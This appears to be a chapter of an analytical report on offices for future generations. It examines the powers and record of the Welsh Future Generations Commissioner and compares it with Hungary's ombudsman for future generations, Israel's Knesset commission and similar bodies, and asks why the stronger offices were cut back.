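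In November 2025, Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that his power to conduct reviews under section 20 was the strongest he had, though not a strong one. Public bodies must take part in a review, provide evidence and respond to his recommendations, he said, but "They're not required to deliver on those recommendations." The committee published its review of the Act's first decade as *Fit for the Future?* (2026).

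The Act's wording is stricter than that, because a body must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or an alternative plan. In practice, Walker seems to be about right, because the body decides for itself whether its reason is good, and the Act sets no standard for the alternative plan. Suppose the Commissioner recommends that a health board move money from hospital beds into preventing diabetes. The board could reply that it can't spare the beds this winter, or that it will run a smaller campaign about diet instead. Either reply would probably satisfy section 22, as long as the board published it.

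The duty to take reasonable steps also applies only to recommendations from section 20 reviews, and most of the Commissioner's recommendations appear elsewhere. The Commissioner must publish a Future Generations Report on how public bodies should improve before each Senedd election, and Walker's 2025 edition contained 50 recommendations.

### What the office has to show for ten years

Howe carried out the only two section 20 reviews before Project Ynni. Her 2020 review covered how public bodies buy goods and services. Her 2022 review covered the Welsh Government's internal workings and how it applies the Act to its own work.

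The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Senedd committee that these reviews took a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had led to any change. The committee thought Commissioners had used the power effectively, but its report gives little detail on what the reviewed bodies did differently. Howe said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act. This is plausible, since few chief executives want a public investigation, but the threat is not very credible when there have been only two reviews in ten years.

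Reviews are rare partly because they cost extra. The office used to build up reserves for years in which it planned a review, but accounting changes mean it can no longer hold them. Howe pointed out that Commissioners depend on ministers for the money, which is awkward when those ministers are under review.

The best-known decision linked to the Act came in 2019, when Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, refused to build the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport. Section 20 was not involved, though Howe had argued publicly against the road. Drakeford cited both cost and environmental damage. The Act and the Commissioner may well have strengthened the environmental case, but the cost gave him a reason to reject the road anyway.

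The same difficulty affects most of the office's other claims. *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* (Price, 2026) largely repeats the office's own account of its influence, which includes a new school curriculum, greener transport policy, more Welsh vegetables in school dinners and a government commitment to tackle pollution in all Welsh rivers instead of only the protected ones. The Commissioner probably contributed to some of these changes. But there is no otherwise identical country without a Commissioner to compare Wales with, and Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the committee how hard it is to show that the Act caused a particular decision.

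The government's replies to recommendations are easier to check. The Welsh Government (2026) published a table of responses to the 46 recommendations that Walker's 2025 report addressed to it. The Senedd committee endorsed five of the report's recommendations, and the government had accepted none of them outright:

| Walker's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Review the Act and how well it works | "Considering positively for the future" |
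| Simplify the partnerships between public bodies | Accepted in principle |
| Ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time | Rejected |
| Set budgets earlier and for several years at once | Accepted in principle |
| Have public bodies map and increase their preventative spending | Accepted in principle |

Ministers rejected ring-fencing because it takes away public bodies' freedom to manage their own budgets and because preventative spending is hard to separate from the rest. The committee accepted that ring-fencing had risks but did not think the difficulty of separating the spending was a good enough excuse. The government's responses also tend to be vaguer where the recommendation would cost more. For example, it said it supported multi-year budgets but had to work around the UK's budgets and elections.

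### Few victories in court

Courts might still be able to enforce the Act when ministers turn down a recommendation, but so far this has not worked. Wales Environment Link, Climate Cymru and the Pembrokeshire Coast National Park told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, mentioned failed attempts to challenge planning decisions about fast-food outlets.

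Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act in the previous government, said that it gives people no legally enforceable rights against public bodies and called this an "intentional policy choice". The aim was to encourage better decisions.

Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thinks courts could enforce some parts of the Well-being of Future Generations Act. Public bodies have to take account of the five ways of working and of guidance from ministers, and a judge could check whether they did. Because these duties concern procedure, someone who successfully challenged a council's approval of a building might only get the council to reconsider. The council could then consult everyone properly and approve the same building again. Smyth notes that the rules on environmental impact assessments are also procedural, and courts have long been willing to enforce those. Procedural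 duties can be worth having if delay is expensive or if the evidence a body must consider changes some minds.

There has been one success of a sort outside the courts. Price reports that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, used the Act to win an appeal against a short-term licence. The farm had a lot to lose and would keep what it won, so it had a strong incentive to appeal, as Olson's theory would predict. Future generations may benefit too, if seaweed farming is as good for the sea as its supporters believe. But they benefit only because a present-day business happens to share their interests, and for many distant harms no such business will exist.

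### What the auditor and the Senedd found

In April 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, published *No Time to Lose*, his report on how public bodies were applying the Act. According to the Senedd committee, he found that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing long-term planning and day-to-day decisions. But he also found that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, and that it was not producing the system-wide change its designers had intended. He said the health system in particular still needed to improve.

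The committee took evidence from May to December 2025, and its March 2026 report reached much the same conclusion, that progress was mixed. The committee also spoke to nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew about the Act. They liked its aims once someone explained them, but many felt that public bodies ignored their views. One participant said the council listened about minor matters, such as choosing benches for a park, but never about anything important.

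Professionals know the Act much better. In a survey of the office's stakeholders, nearly 80 per cent said they understood it at least fairly well. But the Building Communities Trust, which works with local groups, said many of those groups knew little or nothing about it. In Dai's model, a government responds to people who have both information and votes. In Wales, the people who know about the Act are mostly officials and staff of national charities, and most voters don't know there is anything to be angry about. Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, contrasted the low awareness in Wales with the interest the Act attracts abroad.

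Several witnesses thought public bodies were following the Act only on paper. Peter Davies, a former Sustainable Development Commissioner, described bodies that comply through a process separate from the one they use to plan their real work. The Institute of Welsh Affairs talked of "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the Act's language while continuing to undermine it. Research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that the Act had led public bodies to make only simple changes to how they involve people, or none at all.

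The committee thought the failure mattered most in prevention. Prevention is a good test of whether an organisation takes the future seriously, because it requires spending now for savings that arrive years later, perhaps in somebody else's budget. The Welsh Sports Association complained that decision-makers too often cut services with long-term benefits to deal with short-term financial pressure, which the Act was meant to discourage. According to Wales Environment Link, an estimated half of Welsh Government spending has a negative effect on the climate and nature.

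The office's small size may be part of the explanation. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that it has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector of almost £30 billion. That is about £29,000 for each of the 55 public bodies, which would hardly pay for one full-time member of staff per body even if the office spent nothing on reports, advice to ministers or work with businesses. Most witnesses who commented thought the office was good value. The Auditor General had not tried to measure its value for money and said that doing so for the Act as a whole would be difficult, if not impossible.

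Some of the disappointment may also be premature. The Welsh Government planned a 20-year programme of cultural change, and the first decade included Brexit, the Covid-19 pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living. The Auditor General's evidence suggests that the Act has changed how officials talk and sometimes how they plan. It's harder to find cases where the Act led a public body to give up something it badly wanted.

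### A coach or a regulator?

Walker's deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, told the committee that some of Wales's commissioners are regulators, some champion a particular group, and one, the Future Generations Commissioner, is a promoter.

| Type | What the commissioner does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets legal standards and checks that organisations meet them | Welsh Language Commissioner, Information Commissioner |
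| Champion | Protects the rights of a particular group, usually with a declaration of rights behind them | Children's Commissioner, Older People's Commissioner |
| Promoter | Encourages and advises organisations, rather like a coach | Future Generations Commissioner |

Walker called his own type of commissioner the weakest. The Children's Commissioner can rely on a body of recognised rights and can meet the children. The Future Generations Commissioner's title also suggests a champion for a group who need one, but people who do not exist yet cannot be met and have no comparable declaration of rights, although some philosophers think that they can have rights as a type, as the previous section explained.

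The committee found opinion fairly evenly split on whether the office should have more power to enforce the Act. Supporters of the present arrangement argue that public bodies are open with a Commissioner who helps them and would be more guarded with one who might take them to court. Officials might also concentrate on proving they had complied instead of looking for better decisions. Howe, Davidson and Crompton broadly supported the current approach. The School of International Futures, a non-profit, thought Wales had balanced support and scrutiny better than most countries that had tried something similar. Two academics mentioned Israel, whose commissioner could delay legislation and whose office did not outlast its first term.

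The Welsh Local Government Association, however, said that the Act provides no obvious way to test whether a decision advances the goals and states no consequences if it doesn't. Wales Environment Link thought that giving advice had been right for the first few years, while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but that this approach had to change.

The Welsh NHS Confederation, Natural Resources Wales and the Vale of Glamorgan Council, which all preferred the present system, are or represent bodies that the Commissioner can review, so they may simply not want stronger regulation. But the Local Government Association represents such bodies too, and it wanted something stronger. The argument from openness is also serious, because an office with £1.6 million depends on people telling it things.

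Still, the Commissioner's present coaching approach should work well with a council that cares about the long term but isn't sure what to do. It is much less useful when a public body understands what future generations need and has decided to spend the money on something else.

To strengthen the office, the witnesses suggested letting a Commissioner issue directions to bodies that fail to comply, or refer them to an independent process led by an ombudsman. Howe supported the general approach but wanted a formal way to follow up on section 20 reviews and a power to go to court if a body failed to comply with one. This suggests that she found the existing duty to follow recommendations of little use on its own.

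The committee went further than Howe in one respect. It recommended that the next government strengthen accountability and consider letting the Commissioner start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals (Recommendation 7). The Commissioner would not have to conduct a section 20 review first. The committee rejected anything much tougher because it worried about damaging the office's relationship with public bodies.

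This would deal with one of the main problems future generations face, because someone would have standing (the right to bring a particular claim) without having to show a personal injury or pay for a campaign themselves. But unless the Senedd also rewrote the duties being enforced, the Commissioner might win a case and only get a council to follow the right procedure. A judge would struggle to apply a goal such as "a more prosperous Wales", since both sides in most planning disputes could claim to serve it. The Commissioner would also need money for lawyers.

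In Recommendation 8, the committee wanted ministers to fix the rule that stops the office from saving money for reviews in the short term, and the Senedd to appoint and fund the Commissioner directly in the longer term. The First Minister appoints the Commissioner and the Welsh Government sets the budget, an arrangement the committee called a potential threat to the office's independence and frankness. The Auditor General doesn't depend on ministers for his budget in this way.

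Moving the budget to the Senedd would mean that any cut at least had to get past members of other parties in public. Politics would still affect the budget, because the governing party usually has a large share of the votes there. This may be the more important of the two recommendations, because a Commissioner who could sue the government, but whose budget the government controlled, would have to weigh each lawsuit against the risk of a cut.

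Hutt had told the committee that she saw no need for further enforcement powers, though she was open to adjusting how the office pays for reviews. Walker wanted the Act to remain encouraging, whatever enforcement mechanism the Senedd chose. He later "warmly welcomed" the committee's report, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations Discussion Paper* (2026).

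### The government elected in 2026

A new government took over responsibility for all this after the Senedd election of May 2026. It is led by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, with Rhun ap Iorwerth as First Minister. In *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) was pleased that the government's commitments on a national food strategy, Welsh ownership of renewable energy and nature recovery matched some of his recommendations. One of the party's manifesto promises is that a quarter of the vegetables in Welsh school meals will come from Wales by 2030. The overlap with his recommendations doesn't prove that Walker influenced the party, since a nationalist party has its own reasons to support Welsh food and Welsh-owned energy.

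The new government's programme also includes an independent office to hold public authorities to account when they miss environmental targets. If this office gets real powers, it could act more like a regulator for future generations than the Commissioner has, at least on the environment. James Hitchcock of the Welsh Rewilding Alliance welcomed the office but found the programme as a whole too slow. His article *The Welsh Government's new Programme must go further to restore nature* (2026) notes that the main climate and nature plan will not be ready until 2028, and that only about 2 per cent of the programme's words are about climate or nature. The word count is a crude measure of the government's intentions, but the 2028 date is a fairer criticism, because the next Senedd election is due in 2030 and the government will have little time to carry out the plan before then.

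The committee asked the new government for a rapid review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in place before the 2030 election, so it is too early to treat a lack of announcements on Recommendations 7 and 8 as a refusal. Walker had also asked the government for a response by 1 November 2026, but the press does not seem to have covered any response. Later in November, according to Price, ministers answered his call for a pause on new AI data centres by saying that they were working on a planning policy and that existing checks would apply.

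In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales expects new well-being objectives from the government, a new report on future trends, and probably a review of local well-being plans around the 2027 council elections. Because the Senedd is moving from five-year to four-year terms, the Commissioner and the Auditor General will also have to produce their main reports more often. Hutt thought this might give the Commissioner's office more influence by tying it to the political calendar, but more frequent reporting will also leave its small staff less time for investigations.

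### The office and the four tasks

The Commissioner can demand information during a section 20 review, and so is better placed than most proxies to detect a breach. Knowing where to look is harder, partly because public bodies don't have to send the office their objectives, plans or annual reports. Walker has asked for a law that would make them. The bodies' objectives also cover different periods, some more than a decade long, and they don't measure progress in a common way. Walker told the committee that this makes it impossible to assess how well they are meeting their objectives.

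The Auditor General also examines public bodies, but he said that the Act restricts him to looking mainly at how they set their objectives. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, Wales has two police patrols, both limited in what they cover, and few fire alarms, because most residents don't know the Act exists. In the earlier example of the ten chemical firms, the Commissioner could investigate the environmental regulator that let them exceed the limit, but not the firms themselves. The Commissioner's office would first have to hear about the problem, which routine paperwork might not reveal.

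The office is best at making breaches public. It must publish the results of every review, and ministers must put the Future Generations Report before the Senedd. A public body that rejects a review's recommendation must give its reasons in writing, where journalists and opposition politicians can criticise them. This gives the office an advantage over an NGO, whose private letters a minister can leave unanswered. But few people read the documents. The Local Government Association said that reports under the Act are often ignored, and Walker thinks the government's annual report on the well-being goals deserves more attention from politicians and the media.

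The Commissioner cannot fine anyone, stop a decision or make a body carry out a recommendation it has a reason to refuse. A review does take up officials' time and may embarrass them, and Howe's experience suggests that this is sometimes enough. This pressure probably works best on organisations that care about their reputation for long-term thinking, and least well on a minister who expects to win votes by ignoring the Commissioner.

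The office has lasted ten years and a change of Commissioner, and its work has continued under a new governing party. But it may have survived partly because ignoring it has rarely had consequences. No government has yet had to decide whether to keep funding a Commissioner who had just beaten it in court. If the Senedd adopts Recommendation 7 without Recommendation 8, the next Commissioner could be the first to put a government in that position. The committee wanted the new funding arrangements in law by early 2029, so that they would apply from that Commissioner's first day.

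## Why were Hungary's ombudsman and Israel's commissioner cut back?

Hungary and Israel set up offices for future generations before Wales did, and both offices had stronger powers than the Welsh Commissioner has today. Israel's Commission for Future Generations, which worked inside the parliament, closed in 2006 after one five-year term. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations (an ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints against public authorities) took office in 2008 and became a deputy in a larger office in 2012. Politicians probably got rid of Israel's commission because it was strong enough to bother them, but there is another good explanation for what happened in Hungary.

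### Campaigners design an ombudsman

In May 2000 the Hungarian environmental group Védegylet ("Protect the Future") proposed an ombudsman for future generations. László Sólyom, who had been the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, drafted the bill and compared the ombudsman to a guardian who acts for a child. The political parties showed little interest, so Védegylet and other groups set up a committee that November to do the job unofficially. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) reports that the committee followed the procedures in the draft bill, took up cases of serious environmental harm and published annual reports on them.

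The bill to create Hungary's ombudsman for future generations failed in parliament twice. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné 2010), written by a legal adviser in the ombudsman's office, describes how campaigners won over all five parties in 2007. The Alliance of Free Democrats wanted a cheaper state, so the drafters made room for the new post by abolishing a deputy's post in the civil rights ombudsman's office. The main opposition party liked the idea of an official with strong powers to investigate the government. All the parties also wanted to show that they could still cooperate after a political crisis caused by a leaked speech in which the prime minister talked about hiding budget information before an election.

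Védegylet held a press conference as soon as the parties had agreed, and after that none of them could back out without political damage. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in late 2007, with about 85 per cent of the powers Védegylet had proposed. A small group of altruists had got a public office created for future generations, although Olson thought such groups were too rare to matter.

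Choosing the ombudsman took longer. The President had to nominate someone and two thirds of parliament had to agree. Sólyom, who was President by then, did not consult the parties, and they voted down his first three nominees. On 26 May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer, for six years. By the end of the year he had a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, two biologists, two economists, an engineer, a climate expert and a doctor.

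### What Fülöp could do

Fülöp could not stop environmentally damaging legislation himself. Ministries had to consult him on bills that affected the environment, he could speak in parliament, and he could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, but the judges decided whether to strike it down. Later descriptions sometimes exaggerate these powers. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Hungarian Parliament’s Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, the Ombudsman for Future Generations* (2014), for example, describes the ombudsman as able to stop such legislation.

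His powers over public authorities were stronger. Anyone could complain to him, and he could open an investigation himself. He generally had to wait until the complainant had used up the ordinary appeals, and he could not take a case that had already gone to court or whose final decision was more than a year old. His staff could enter any premises and read any document without a court's permission. They sent a draft of their findings to everyone involved, then published a final version. His recommendations were not binding, but the authority had to answer them by a deadline.

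Accounts differ on whether Hungary's ombudsman, Fülöp, could suspend a harmful decision. The *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) lists suspension among the measures he could take. Tóth Ambrusné writes that he could only ask for a suspension, if the decision looked illegal at first sight and might do irreversible damage. The second account is probably right. In a dispute over regional water companies, Fülöp asked a state property council to suspend its decision until he had finished investigating, and the request led to an argument about whether the matter was within his remit. He could also tell a private polluter to stop and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, ask a court to suspend the activity.

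He could appeal against environmental decisions in court or join a case somebody else had brought, neither of which the Welsh Commissioner can do. By the time of his first report, he had joined four cases and started one.

Fülöp also had a legal duty to monitor and evaluate how Hungary carried out international conventions on the environment, nature conservation and the common heritage of mankind, and to help prepare the national reports those conventions require. He was therefore much closer than the Welsh Commissioner to being an official enforcer of international commitments. In one follow-up investigation, he examined whether the environment ministry had corrected the faults he had found in how it distributed the money Hungary earned by selling spare emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol.

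Fülöp did not always get the information he had a legal right to. Ministries sometimes sent him their bills too late for him to say much, and sometimes withheld documents he needed for an investigation. The law entitled him to help form Hungary's position in the European Union, but by 2010 the government had not given him the relevant papers.

### Noise, smells and a power station

The office received 422 complaints between mid-2008 and the end of 2009. It opened 271 investigations and finished 97. It issued formal statements in 37 cases, and in 26 it found impropriety. Any new office with untrained staff would have a backlog, but nearly two thirds of the investigations were still open.

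Most of the complaints concerned local building plans, and a very large number were about noise. Many of those about air pollution were really about smells. The office observed that people paid less attention to rivers, lakes and nature. The fire-alarm model would predict this, because people complain about harm they can hear or smell. But future generations can't complain, so an ombudsman who represents them and relies on complaints will spend most of his time on present nuisances such as factory noise unless he sets some aside for other work. Fülöp set time aside for six-year research projects on climate policy and sustainable villages.

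Fülöp described his two largest cases in an interview with Johnson and Asquith. In one, the defence ministry wanted to build a military radar station above Pécs, a city of 160,000 people, in the protective zone around one of the city's drinking water reservoirs. The city and an NGO sued, and at their request Fülöp's office supported them with four long letters of legal argument. After two years the Supreme Court cancelled the ministry's building permit. It's hard to say how much the letters contributed. The plaintiffs were a city government and an organised group of living people, who would probably have fought the case without him.

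The other case was a 50-megawatt straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs, close to the Tokaj vineyards, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Lorries would have made 200 round trips a day to bring in straw from as far as 80 kilometres away. The authorities issued every permit without assessing the plant's effect on the vineyards. Fülöp concluded that this was wrong and that Hungary was not properly carrying out the World Heritage Convention, the treaty that protects such places. The authority in charge rejected his recommendations. He sued and lost, and by 2010 the case had gone to the Supreme Court.

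Fülöp still got some of what he wanted. The culture ministry accepted his recommendation to write a World Heritage Act, which Hungary had failed to produce for more than twenty years, and involved his office in the drafting. The power station's financial backers also seemed to have withdrawn, and Fülöp thought the long local conflict had put them off. He had helped to prolong that conflict, so he was not a neutral judge of its effect, and investors had other reasons to be nervous in 2009. Even so, he found a treaty breach, published his finding, went to court over it, and got a ministry to start repairing the law.

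Smaller cases went well when nobody had much money at stake. A district of Budapest dropped a plan for denser building beside a crowded motorway after Fülöp objected. But the council of Páty, a village near the capital, refused to reverse its approval of a golf course, a hotel and at least 1,400 homes. Tóth Ambrusné reports that when a large investment was involved, the developer or the council usually questioned Fülöp's right to investigate, as Chaudoin's model would predict. Fülöp also sent the prime minister criticisms of the 2010 state budget and presented them at a conference, but they had no effect.

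### From commissioner to deputy

Hungary adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in 2011. On 1 January 2012, a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the country's four ombudsmen, who had covered civil rights, data protection, minorities and future generations. The ombudsmen for minorities and future generations became the Commissioner's deputies, and data protection went to a new authority. Fülöp resigned later that year, less than four years into his six-year term. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the Commissioner's office, links his resignation to the merger. *Solutions*, a sustainability magazine, reported "huge dismay" among civil society groups and similar offices abroad.

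Two thirds of parliament still elect the deputy, who keeps the title of Ombudsman for Future Generations. But the deputy needs the Commissioner for most of what Fülöp could do alone:

| | Fülöp, 2008–2011 | The deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | Opened and ran his own | Can propose one and take part, but the Commissioner runs it |
| Constitutional Court | Could petition it directly | Can petition only through the Commissioner |
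| Bills | Commented directly | Comments through the Commissioner, but can address parliamentary committees |
| Public statements and proposals | Issued his own | Issues his own |

The one safeguard is that if the Commissioner refuses the deputy's request to open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court, he has to explain the refusal in his annual report to parliament. Debisso and Szabó write that, up to 2021, no Commissioner had ever rejected an investigation the deputy proposed. They take this as a sign of an excellent working relationship, but it could also mean that deputies don't propose investigations they expect the Commissioner to reject. Marcel Szabó succeeded Fülöp as ombudsman and served from 2012 to 2016, so he is well placed to know but isn't a neutral judge.

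The deputy's mandate is broader than Fülöp's, which was to protect the right to a healthy environment. The deputy has to protect "the interests of future generations", which could include state debt, schools or health care. Debisso and Szabó admit that the deputy won't really be able to act on this mandate until the institution is better established.

The deputy's remaining power is mostly persuasion. In 2015 he called on the government to save one of the last habitats of a species of mole-rat, of which about 400 were left in the wild, and the national park authority proposed protecting the largest Hungarian site. In 2016 he drafted a resolution to plant a tree for every newborn. Parliament turned it down, though in 2020 the government announced that it would plant ten for each. Both efforts led to some action, but nobody powerful had much reason to oppose either idea.

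### The weaker office wins in court

The deputy has had more success in the Constitutional Court. In 2014 parliament was considering a law that would have let government bodies whose main job was not conservation take over nature reserves from the national parks. The deputy published a statement arguing that this would be unconstitutional. In 2015 the court cited his statement when it struck down the clauses allowing the transfers, before they took effect.

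In 2017 the government proposed an amendment to give more weight to the economic uses of forests. The deputy told several parliamentary committees that it was unconstitutional, but parliament passed it anyway. He then asked the Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Court, which in 2020 found several parts unconstitutional. The judges agreed that the amendment mainly served forest owners. The first report of Fülöp's independent office records no comparable victory over an act of parliament. By then the office had filed one petition with the court and was planning four more.

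Members of parliament brought a case about the sale of land in Natura 2000 areas, which are nature sites protected under EU law. In 2017 the court invited the deputy to submit a detailed opinion, the first time it had done so. According to Debisso and Szabó, the court went on to treat the core duty to protect biodiversity, which Hungary had accepted in a UN convention, as a rule from which no state may depart. Few international lawyers would read the convention so strongly, but the case shows that a domestic court can make a treaty promise binding on its own government.

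The deputy won these cases because the new constitution gave the judges a rule to apply, not because his own powers were strong. Article P obliges the state and everyone else to preserve forests, water, native species and cultural treasures for future generations. The court had also held since 1994 that the state may not lower the existing level of environmental protection without a compelling reason.

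The same reforms made the Commissioner's access to the court more valuable. Before 2012, any citizen could ask the court to review a law. Since then, according to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Report on the Activities of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights* (2012), people who want a law reviewed have had to go through the government, a quarter of the members of parliament or the Commissioner. An environmental group that wants to challenge a law therefore needs the ombudsman's office more than it did in Fülöp's time, and the office can refuse its request.

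Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election could not by itself restore Fülöp's old post as an independent ombudsman. The Fundamental Law prescribes one Commissioner with two deputies, so restoring the post would require a constitutional amendment passed by two thirds of all members of parliament. A government with a smaller majority could give the deputy more staff or money. If enough of the opposition agreed, it could also change the ordinary law on what he may do alone.

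### Israel's power to delay

Israel's commission was part of the Knesset, the country's parliament. Knesset member Yosef Lapid proposed it in a private bill in October 2000, and the law passed in March 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been the legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee, was the first and only commissioner.

The Israeli commissioner's influence came from his role in the legislative procedure. The Knesset's secretariat sent him every bill, and he told the Speaker which ones mattered for future generations. The chair of the committee handling each of those bills then had to invite him to the debate and agree the timing with him, so that he had reasonable time to collect data and write an assessment. A summary of his assessment went to the whole Knesset with the bill. The law covered twelve fields, including the environment, health, the economy and technology.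 He could also demand information from any body that the state auditor inspects, unless a minister objected on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety.

This procedure did not let Shoham reject or amend a bill. Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), a copy of the commission's introductory paper, says he could also initiate bills, but the law printed in its appendix lists only assessments, reports and advice among his functions. He could, however, delay a bill by taking his time over the assessment. Suppose a governing coalition wants to pass a planning bill before the summer recess, which is three weeks away, and the commissioner needs two months for his assessment. The committee chair could argue with him about how much time is reasonable, but it would be quicker to drop the clause he dislikes.

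The commission's paper openly describes bargains of this kind, in which a committee could agree changes to a bill with the commissioner in advance so that he did not need to submit an opinion. This probably suited both sides, but it meant his most successful interventions left the least evidence. In terms of the four tasks, he gave up some of his ability to make a problem public in return for a better chance of fixing it.

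The World Future Council, a foundation that promotes such offices, considers this an informal veto, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)*. But in a passage quoted in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham wrote that a commissioner could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He therefore used the power rarely and behind the scenes. His account suggests that Ekeli may be right about the threat of delay, but that the majority will resent it.

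The commission worked on water policy, the enforcement of marine pollution rules, and a law to protect the Mediterranean coast. Shoham also sat on the committee that prepared a new pension law. He recommended asking the European Union to assess the environmental effects of free-trade agreements around the Mediterranean, and he wanted a law to stop the Israeli government from joining such agreements before studying their effects. As in Wales, it is unclear how much any of these laws owed to him.

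When Shoham's term ended, the commission closed. Teschner, who studied it for the Knesset's research centre, attributes the closure to its cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had mixed facts with value judgements and that an outsider was taking over the members' role. The complaint has some merit. An unelected commissioner can tell a committee that a pension fund will run out of money in 2040, but he is making policy if he holds up the bill until the committee acts.

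The law gave Israel's commissioner decent protection against dismissal. The Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only if a committee agreed. But the post could be left empty once his five-year term ended, because the law's timetable for appointing a successor applied only "if at all possible". The members whose bills he could delay also decided whether the office should continue.

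### Did Hungary's ombudsman pay for his powers?

Hungary looks similar at first. Fidesz supported the ombudsman in 2007, when it was in opposition, because he would investigate the government. After Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in the 2010 election, the ombudsman, Fülöp, was investigating a Fidesz government, and within two years he had lost his independence. Parties may well be less willing to support a watchdog once they are in office.

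In the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' report, Máté Szabó, the general ombudsman at the time, gives reasons for the merger that are unrelated to power stations or golf courses. He says he had been calling for a single institution for years. Parliament had created the four posts at different times and for different reasons, and the ombudsmen did not cooperate well. They had no common procedure for complaints, so nobody could say how many people had complained, to which ombudsman, or about what. Most European countries have only one ombudsman. Szabó did have something to gain, because he became the head of the merged office.

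The treatment of the other ombudsmen is better evidence. Tóth Ambrusné writes that Fülöp had stronger powers than any of his three colleagues. Parliament demoted him and the minorities ombudsman, whose powers were weaker, in the same way. If it had wanted to punish Fülöp for using his powers, it would not have needed to demote the minorities ombudsman. The new data protection authority could also impose heavy fines, which no ombudsman had been able to do, so the reform did not simply take power away from officials who had a lot of it.

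However, the merger doesn't fully explain why the deputy couldn't open his own investigations. The four ombudsmen already shared an office, and Parliament could have given them one complaints desk and one set of statistics while still letting him do so. Whoever decided against this may have thought an institution with one head needed one person to make the decisions, or may have been glad to see a troublesome official kept in check. Both could be true, and it's difficult to tell how much each mattered without records of what ministers said to one another.

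Fülöp also had different opponents from Shoham. He annoyed developers, local councils and some ministries, but by his own account he had almost unanimous support from parliament's environment committee and little or no resistance from either side of parliament. A small group of resentful legislators could not have demoted him anyway. The law protected him about as well as an ordinary law can. His term was two years longer than parliament's, and only a two-thirds majority of members could dismiss him, but this could not protect him from a party that held two thirds of the seats and was rewriting the constitution.

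### Offices that have lasted

New Zealand has had a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment since 1987. Debisso and Szabó consider this office and the Welsh one much closer to the Hungarian model than Norway's ombudsperson for children is. The New Zealand commissioner can investigate public authorities, demand information and report to parliament, but can't overturn a decision or make anyone follow a recommendation. The office has survived under governments of both main parties.

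This suggests that the kind of power matters. Fülöp and the New Zealand commissioner could both open investigations on their own initiative, which embarrasses officials but doesn't stop them from acting. Shoham could hold up a bill, and Fülöp could ask a court to halt a project. If strong powers do shorten an office's life, these blocking powers are probably the ones that do.

Finland took another approach with its Committee for the Future, which parliament set up in 1993 and made permanent in 2000. Its members are ordinary members of parliament who study long-term questions and respond to the government's reports on the future, but rarely deal with bills. Kopča (2024), in *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, a bachelor's thesis, notes that it is debatable whether the committee represents future generations, since it promotes thinking about the future rather than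 speaking for the people who will live in it. The committee does have an advantage in surviving, because it has no outsiders, and Israeli members of parliament had complained of interference by an outsider. But members whose parties are in government would find it awkward to expose that government's broken promises.

But weak bodies can be short-lived too. New Zealand's Commission for the Future studied the country's long-term prospects and had no power to block anything. It began in 1977 and was gone by 1982, lasting about as long as Israel's.

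### Six cases

Kopča compared the Welsh and Israeli offices and interviewed one senior person from each. He recommends, among other things, that new offices rely on advisory and investigative powers. This may be good advice, but a comparison of two countries can't establish it, especially when they also differ in their party systems, their security problems and the decade in which they tried the idea.

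He chose these two because of a 2023 study by von Knebel, who rated nine institutions from 0 to 5 on seven measures. Wales had the highest average, 4.1, while Israel got 1.5 and New Zealand's Commission for the Future 1.2. These scores can't be used to explain why some offices last, because longevity is one of the seven measures, and Israel's commission scored low partly because it closed.

The record is too small to show whether strong powers make such a body more likely to be closed or demoted. Three of the six bodies discussed so far (Hungary's original ombudsman, Israel's commission, the two in New Zealand, Finland's committee and the Welsh Commissioner) were closed or demoted. Those three include Hungary's and Israel's, which can be counted as the two with strong powers. On a rough calculation, if power made no difference, the chance that both would be among the three would be 3/6 ×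 2/5, or 20 per cent. Most researchers would consider that too high to count the result as evidence that power mattered.

The result also depends on which offices we call strong. New Zealand's environment commissioner has considerable investigative powers. If it counts as a third strong office, two of the three strong offices were cut back and one of the three weak ones was. Cutting back three of the six at random would include at least two strong ones half the time. Anyone sorting these offices into strong and weak also already knows which survived, and that may influence how they sort them.

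Researchers disagree on how many such institutions there are. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, counted four national institutions, a UN report from the same year listed eight, and von Knebel rated nine. Some of the surviving institutions are also young. The Welsh office, for example, has lasted only about twice as long as Israel's did.

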